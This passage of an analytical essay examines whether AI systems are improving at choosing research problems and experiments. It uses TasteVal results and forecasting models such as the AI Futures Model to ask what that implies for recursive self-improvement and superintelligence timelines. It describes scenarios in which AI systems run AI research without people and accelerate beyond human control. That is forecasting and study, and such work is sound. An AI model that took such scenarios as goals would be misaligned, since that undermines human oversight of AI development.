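Anthropic's next-step scores come from 129 moments. If the two models' errors were independent, the rise of 13 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The improvement was probably real, but it could have been anywhere from about 1 to 25 points.

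Jaffe and Sherburn's two trends come from the same experiments. They differ partly because a small improvement in the score can take a lot of computing late in a project. Suppose an expert's score rises by one point each time the computing doubles, from 10 points after 20 hours of computing to 11 after 40. A model that is always one point ahead reaches 11 after 20 hours and finishes on 12. Its final score is only 9% higher than the expert's, but it needs half as much computing to reach the expert's final score. A forecaster has to decide whether reaching a known result sooner matters more than getting a better one.

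The faster trend is also recent. Before December 2025, efficiency doubled about every 14 months. At that rate, it would have improved 1.6-fold over the next nine months, compared with eightfold at the later rate. The current doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so extending the trend by a year gives an improvement of anywhere from 5-fold to more than 130-fold.

The absence of a trend on *TASTE* is weak evidence against rapid progress in judging proposals. If average accuracy had risen steadily by ten points over the nine months, results from 19 models would have shown the rise only about 70% of the time, even if the models had differed only in release date and luck. A rise of two or three points would probably have gone undetected.

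Training on citations produced a large gain, but that gain came from giving one model suitable examples. It shows that a model can learn to predict a particular outcome with enough data, but it doesn't provide a rate of improvement that a forecaster can extrapolate.

### Can AI systems acquire taste faster than people?

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut argues that research taste consists largely of rules of thumb learned from doing experiments. Textbooks and interviews can pass on some of these rules, but the rules become less useful as a field moves away from the conditions in which people learned them. On this view, an AI system that absorbed everything researchers had written would get a substantial boost, but would still need new experiments to keep up with the field.

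Suppose a laboratory gains *g* useful lessons a month, and a fraction *d* of its accumulated lessons goes out of date each month. Its stock of current lessons will settle at

*g*/*d*.

If a laboratory learns 100 new lessons a month and 5% of its existing lessons go out of date each month, its stock of current lessons settles at 2,000. If the laboratory learns twice as fast but the field also changes twice as fast, the stock stays at 2,000. Faster research could therefore leave an AI system's taste no better suited to the problems it faces.

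AI systems have an important advantage here because many copies can work at once and share what they learn. People in a laboratory also share experience, but much of it is lost in conversation and writing. With enough computing power for the experiments, a thousand copies could learn more in a month than one scientist does in a career.

AI systems can also learn from records of human research. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 13,271 research decisions from the version histories of code behind 599 machine learning papers. The original researchers had later abandoned or replaced about 24% of these decisions, and a published paper would often leave such decisions out. One AI model drew general lessons from 19 projects, and another used those lessons to predict the next decision in 134 others.

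The average score for similarity to the real decision, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.33 without lessons from the project histories and 1.62 with them. Lessons from the finished papers gave no improvement on average, and shuffling the order of the decisions removed nearly all the benefit. So the histories contain useful information about how projects develop, although the score measures agreement with what people did, not whether their decisions were wise. Only about 4% of the papers the researchers considered had a usable history.

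Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* gives another reply, that AI could invent learning methods that need as little experience as people do, or less. But it describes how an AI already superintelligent at AI research might learn the economy's other jobs, so it doesn't explain how AI would first acquire the taste that research requires.

Pooling experience is likely to help most with tactical taste, where feedback is quick. It would also provide more lessons in strategic taste, but would not make them arrive sooner. If the value of a research direction becomes clear only after two years, a thousand copies of an AI system that start today would still wait two years to learn whether they chose well. Shorter projects would reduce the delay, and so would early results that reliably predicted later ones.

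### What can forecasters extrapolate?

The data support a forecast that AI systems will keep getting better at choosing experiments over the next few months, at least when the goal is clear and results arrive quickly. The upward trend includes several models, and the results of Anthropic's next-step test are consistent with it. The rate of improvement a year ahead is much less certain.

There is some evidence that the trend does not depend on a visible score. In four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and told the models only roughly what they had to achieve. This cut the efficiency of both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 by about half, but Opus 5 was still roughly nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5, compared with eight times when the models could see their scores. With so few tasks, the true effect of hiding the score on the rate of progress could be large in either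 direction.

Extending the trend to inventive research would be riskier. An AI reviewer examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. Progress on these tasks has come from tuning, combining and adapting known methods, and it could slow if further gains required new ones.

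The data do not support any particular growth rate for strategic taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's forecasts assume that the parts of research taste they did not measure, including the choice of problem, improve as fast as the part they did. They acknowledge that the forecasts are upper bounds if those parts improve more slowly. Experience inside AI companies does not provide a trend to forecast from either. A risk assessment by the research group METR, which Kanke cites, found no evidence in early 2026 that any of four leading companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

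Forecasters could start to fill this gap by testing older and newer models on the same new set of proposals every six months. With about 625 independent pairs of proposals, they could detect a five-point improvement in agreement with researchers if the two models gave different answers on a fifth of the pairs. To find out whether that improvement led to better research, they would also need to fund some of the projects the models had rejected.

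## What does problem selection imply for the timing of recursive self-improvement?

Nobody has established how quickly AI systems are getting better at choosing problems, but anyone forecasting recursive self-improvement has to assume something about it. Some forecasters give research taste a central role and others leave it out. This choice has little effect on when they expect AI to take over coding, but a large effect on what they expect afterwards.

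### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides this path into three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems automate coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. In the second stage, AI systems automate research taste. This stage ends with what the project calls a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and can do AI research without people. In the third stage, AI systems keep improving themselves and may reach superintelligence. The project defines a superintelligent AI as one whose lead over the best people at virtually every cognitive task is twice as large as the best people's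 lead over the median professional.

The second stage will be short if AI systems already have good taste when they finish automating coding, or if their taste improves quickly after that. Faster coding helps less and less because the company's compute for experiments is limited.

In the model, taste is the value a company gets from each experiment, so

research effort = taste × experiment throughput.

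Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Taste covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company that doubles its taste learns as much from 100 experiments as it used to learn from 200. Problem selection has no separate term, so an AI system that designs superb experiments for poorly chosen problems gets an intermediate value for taste.

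### Extrapolating beyond the best researcher

In December 2025 the project estimated that a top researcher, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. It assumed that every further three standard deviations would multiply the value by another 3.7. An AI six standard deviations above the median would get about 14 times the median value, and one at nine would get about 50 times. The model also caps taste, which lowers the higher figures.

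The evidence for a constant multiplier is a survey of only 12 people. Their answers implied that one standard deviation is worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as it is between the median and the top. Even a large survey could not provide evidence about researchers who are better than any who have ever lived.

The earlier model of picking one project from a list suggests how hard a fiftyfold gain would be to achieve. If project values are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, a judge with perfect foresight gets 3.4 times the average value from a list of ten and about 17 times from a list of a thousand. If the log standard deviation is 2, the judge gets about 120 times the average from a list of a thousand. So better selection could produce a fiftyfold gain if project values are extremely unequal. Otherwise the gain would have to come mostly from thinking of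 better projects or learning more from each experiment.

Another objection is that the model simply averages research taste across the staff, with AI systems replacing whichever researchers they can outperform. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and the best three each have 3.7 times the median taste. Losing those three would lower the average by less than 1%, but it could do far more damage if they choose the research directions that everyone else follows. The project team had planned to replace the simple average but ran out of time.

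The forecast depends partly on who chooses a company's research problems. If a few leaders already set the direction, the company's effective research taste is close to theirs. AI systems that choose problems better than the average researcher would then do little to improve the company's choices until they could also choose better than the leaders.

### How the forecasts have changed

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. The reasons mostly concerned coding. AI systems were completing longer programming tasks sooner than the two had expected, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would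 need to handle.

The August 2026 revision moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It also introduced a simpler way to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made them twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to spring 2028. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

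The forecasters also reconsidered their assumptions about taste after seeing early results from *TasteVal*, the test in which models and experts directed the same coding agent. Lifland raised his estimate of a top researcher's value from 3.7 to 4 times the median, and his estimate of the rate at which AI taste improves with capability by about 10%. Kokotajlo already assumed faster improvement than that and did not change his estimates.

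### When better taste is enough by itself

The fastest scenarios in the model usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before, without further gains from coding or extra chips. In the model, better software gives AI systems better taste, which speeds up research, but each further improvement in software is harder to find.

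Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *S* halves the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Let *T* be research taste. If compute and coding labour stay fixed,

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *b*) × *T*,

in suitable units, where *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that taste improves as software does, so that *T* = *S*^*m*. Substituting this and dividing by *S* gives the growth rate:

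(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *S*^(*m* − *b*).

Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b* − *m*) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up as *S* rises if *m* is greater than *b* and slows down if *m* is less than *b*.

The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In both, *b* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Fast-improving taste (*m* = 0.75) | Slow-improving taste (*m* = 0.25) |
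|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| All ten | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |

Taken literally, the fast case reaches infinite efficiency after about 6.3 years. Real software has limits, so the equation would stop applying before then.

The documentation of the AI Futures Model uses the same equation, with research effort in place of *T*. Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, and throughput stays constant when only taste improves. Taste depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by *S*. When training compute is fixed, taste varies only with *S*, so the condition for acceleration is again that *m* exceeds *b*. The simplified version leaves out the limit on taste and a change made in August, when the project began to allow for the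 time it takes to train a new model before a software improvement can have any effect. Both the limit and the training delay make fast progress less extreme.

In the median case from December, using Lifland's estimates, taste alone fell just short of the threshold. Each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research took 20% longer than the last, although doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations. In this simple version, the speed-up grows as *S*^*m*, so the ratio between successive doubling times is 2^(*b*/*m* − 1). A ratio of 1.2 means that *b* is about 1.26 times *m*, so taste would have to respond about 26% more strongly to better software to reach the threshold. Lifland's two changes in August raise *m* by about 16%, if nothing else changes, which closes more than half the gap.

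So a modest change in one uncertain rate can turn a slowdown into an acceleration. In December the project had not measured this rate directly but had estimated it from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other tasks.

### What measured taste does to the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn have since put their *TasteVal* measurements into the model. They compared each AI system's efficiency at choosing experiments with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Since December 2025, efficiency has doubled with every 4.6-point increase in ECI. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply a doubling about every 8 points.

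| Result in Kokotajlo's version of the model | His own estimates | With the *TasteVal* trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | Mid 2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it rests on a short, uncertain trend. The trend's 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, and the upper end is slightly slower than the rate Kokotajlo had assumed. Before December 2025, efficiency doubled only every 15.7 points, about half his assumed rate.

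The calculation also assumes that problem selection improves as fast as the choice of experiments. If problem selection doesn't improve at all, and the two contribute equally to overall taste (so that taste is the square root of their product), taste would double every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo's own figure, so the chance of a taste-only singularity should fall below 51% instead of rising to 88%. The same measurements can therefore support an earlier or a later forecast, depending on how fast problem selection improves, which nobody has measured.

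### Does incremental progress need much taste?

If AI advances mostly through small steps, as Anthropic argues, a forecaster might not need to know much about problem selection. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the same case in *Automating AI Research* (2026), where he compares AI research mostly to building with Lego rather than to discovering general relativity. He thinks AI systems cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may be able to automate their own development without them, though more slowly.

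Clark estimated a chance of over 60% that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He did not expect this to happen in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a smaller model could come within a year or two. His evidence includes AI's success at coding, reproducing published research and making training programs run faster. He also co-wrote Anthropic's report, so his forecast and the report are not independent endorsements of the argument.

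Clark's forecast depends less on problem selection than it may seem to. An AI system that scaled up a known recipe and fixed whatever broke could build its own successor without ever choosing an original research direction. A forecaster could accept Clark's 60% and still expect the successor to be only a little better than the system that built it. Clark expects AI systems to become more creative if current trends continue. One of his examples was an attempt on about 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which produced 13 solutions, only one of them of broader interest. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities later certified, in November 2026, is far more impressive, but people had posed that problem too.

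The argument from incremental progress is weaker as a case for acceleration on a fixed supply of chips, because each round of scaling up and repairing what breaks needs more compute. If the supply stops growing, researchers have to find improvements that do not depend on scale, and judgement about where to look matters more. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect rapid progress while companies are still adding chips than to expect an explosion driven by software alone.

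Anthropic also suggests that taste might be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. This may well be true of choosing experiments, where results arrive quickly and recent progress has been fast. The comparison is weaker for choosing problems, because the internet contains many jokes and reactions to them, but few records of projects that researchers rejected and how valuable they would have been.

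### Does human selection cap the speed-up?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. AI systems can do more research per unit of compute on the tasks they have already automated, or they can automate more tasks. The tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress from efficiency alone. Standard models of research leave out this limit because they treat all research effort as a single quantity. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

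If choosing problems is one of the tasks that AI can't speed up, Amdahl's law limits how much AI can accelerate research overall, though the limit may be high. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists AI's lack of research taste and weakness at selecting problems among the main reasons to doubt that AI will drive runaway progress in AI research on its own. But it also points out that the sceptics' results set no limit on what AI could achieve with people choosing the direction.

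AI could greatly increase research output even without superhuman taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It includes no acceleration from superhuman taste and assumes that AI systems never automate the last fraction of the work. Most of its simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

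The model does assume, however, that AI systems will eventually do nearly all of the problem selection, because the automated share of the work, *f*, approaches 100%. If problem selection is 5% of the work and humans keep doing it, *f* stops at 95%, and the contribution of human labour stops at 20 times its original level.

That limit matters less than it might appear to, because labour is only one input. In Kwa's model, research output is proportional to

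(*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ,

where *L* is human labour and *C* is compute. The exponent α is probably somewhere around 0.2. Automating 95% of the work then multiplies output by 20^0.2, or about 1.8, if *L* and *C* stay the same. Automating 99% multiplies it by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. Most of the difference that human selection makes in this model is therefore the difference between 1.8 and 2.5, while continued growth in compute has a much larger effect. But the model treats an hour spent choosing a problem like any other hour, so it cannot account for the work that a poor choice wastes.

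Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also list a lack of taste as one reason a shortage of human labour could hold back AI research. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise on the ECI currently makes AI research about 9% more productive, which makes software about 9% more efficient and so adds about 0.6 of a point. To sustain an acceleration without more chips or people, each point would have to produce at least one more, which would require a productivity gain of about 15%.

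The 9% is very uncertain because it comes mainly from what engineers report about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, but they also warn that AI could cause a spurt that fades. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI systems can improve only the one whose results are easy to score. Making that process ten times more efficient makes the whole 1.8 times more efficient, but further improvements to it can't raise this above 2. For larger gains, the AI systems would have to improve the other process, where it is harder to tell which ideas are promising.

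### Counting better judgement as extra researchers

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden reach more dramatic conclusions in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress that comes from better software, without more hardware. They assume that AI has already completely automated AI research, so they do not forecast when it will learn to choose problems.

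Progress then accelerates if *r* is greater than 1, where *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. This condition has the same form as the earlier one, with *r* in place of *m*/*b*. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing values for *r*, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software from wide ranges. The table gives their rounded results.

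| Progress at the recent pace | Happens within a year | Happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden compare progress from software alone with recent progress from software and hardware together, so three years' worth of overall progress in one year means about six years' worth of software improvements. They hold compute constant, which makes the estimates cautious in that respect.

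The method converts better judgement into an equivalent number of extra researchers. If one standard deviation of ability speeds up research as much as tripling the staff, the method counts the more able staff as three times as numerous. One objection is that no number of ordinary researchers may be able to replace an exceptional one. The reply is that the conversion works through many small steps, and a slightly larger team might well match a slightly better one. But chaining those steps together assumes that every further increase in ability is worth as much as the last. The AI Futures Model makes the same assumption when it extrapolates beyond the best researcher.

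The evidence for the size of each step is inconclusive. The median settings of Davidson and Houlden's model imply that ten times more effective training compute speeds up research fourfold, or an *m* of about 0.6. A separate calculation based on a survey of laboratory researchers gives a 2.2-fold speedup, or an *m* of about 0.34. If *b* lies between these values, one estimate implies acceleration and the other does not.

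Historical data could help settle the value of *r*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests an *r* above 1. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, both triple every year, which puts *r* at about 1. But people chose the research problems throughout the period these data cover. If AI systems chose worse ones, the same research effort would produce less progress than the historical relationship predicts.

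### Experiment compute and parallel research

AI companies cannot easily run more experiments by moving chips from elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted only about 10% of its research and development compute to final training runs in 2024, so nearly all of that compute was already available for experiments. The AI Futures Project is very unsure how tight this limit is. Its 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times.

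Better taste would partly make up for scarce chips, because a company would need fewer experiments to make the same progress. AI systems could also design smaller experiments, or concentrate on research that needs fewer chips. Lifland gives that last possibility as one reason to expect faster progress after coding automation than his model predicts.

Extra chips and AI researchers also help only if they can work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI, compares AI research to improving a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Training runs also contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would need to divide up the work,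 avoid repeating one another and combine their results.

Trammell adds a new quantity to the usual models, the technology that lets researchers work in parallel. If it improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing growth to keep accelerating. Nobody has measured how fast this technology is improving. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

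Better taste is a separate way to speed up research, as Trammell acknowledges, because it may reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a project takes six rounds of training runs, each lasting two weeks and depending on the results of the last. Adding a thousand agents won't shorten the project below 12 weeks. An AI system that can tell in advance which three rounds will be informative can finish in six weeks, but it still has to wait for those three rounds to run.

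Delayed feedback could also stop taste from improving as fast as software. The acceleration condition assumes that taste improves whenever *S* does, however quickly *S* improves. If AI systems can learn to choose research directions only by waiting a year or two to see how earlier ones turned out, *m* will fall as progress speeds up.

### If selection stays human

In one scenario, AI systems do nearly all the execution and choose many of the experiments, but people still decide which problems to pursue. Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards this scenario, at least for now, and expects that companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Automated coding could arrive on schedule, and research could become many times faster.

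On fixed hardware, however, progress would tend to slow after the initial gain. If taste stopped improving and *b* were 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency would require about 41% more research effort than the last. More chips and more AI researchers could supply that extra effort for years. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a self-sustaining loop becomes less likely if people remain important to the process. When a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only if the quality of AI researchers matters more than the midpoint of current estimates suggests. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, the loop does not sustain itself at all.

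The clearest sign of this scenario would be a company whose AI systems wrote all the code but whose output fell sharply when those systems also set the research agenda. Its staff would have a growing list of finished experiments and proposals, and would spend more and more time deciding which to pursue. In trials that carried out both AI-chosen and human-chosen projects, the human-chosen ones would continue to produce better results, even as newer models scored higher on tests of coding and experiment design.

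### If AI systems reach parity

If AI systems came to choose research problems as well as the best human researchers, companies could let them run the whole research process. Such a system corresponds to the Superhuman AI Researcher in the AI Futures Model. Under the December estimates, the average researcher has about 1.1 times the median researcher's taste, and raising everyone to the level of the best would make each experiment about 3.4 times as valuable. The gain would be smaller in companies where the best researchers already set the direction for everyone else.

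This speedup would also happen only once. If taste then stayed at that level, any further acceleration would have to come from adding more AI researchers, and would depend on compute for experiments and on how well the researchers could work in parallel. Full automation therefore need not lead to an intelligence explosion, and forecasts of when each will happen should be treated separately.

To establish that AI systems have reached parity with leading researchers, observers would need evidence that they choose whole projects equally well, not only experiments within them. A company could test this by dividing its compute at random between research programmes directed by its best people and programmes directed by AI systems, then comparing the results after a year or more. If the results were about equal, and stayed that way with newer models, it would be fair to claim parity.

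### If AI systems choose better than people

The shortest forecasts depend on taste continuing to improve after it passes the human level. Even then, taste alone accelerates progress only if *m* is greater than *b*. Otherwise, AI systems could be far better than people at choosing problems and still make slower and slower progress, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find. If *m* is greater than *b*, the time from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence could be months, unless retraining, serial experiments or a limit on taste slowed progress.

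In this scenario, projects chosen by AI would beat those chosen by the best researchers, and the margin would grow with each new generation of models. Some of the winning projects would be ones that experienced researchers had rejected, so scores on tests of agreement with people might fall while the research improved.

A widening margin would show that AI taste was superhuman, but not that progress was accelerating. To detect acceleration, forecasters would have to track how long each doubling of software efficiency took, after allowing for growth in chips and staff. If several doublings in a row each took less time than the one before, that would be strong evidence that the feedback loop was sustaining itself. Companies could publish these doubling times, along with the share of experiment compute that AI systems allocate without human approval. Without this information, outsiders would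 find it hard to tell whether rapid progress came from better judgement or more chips.
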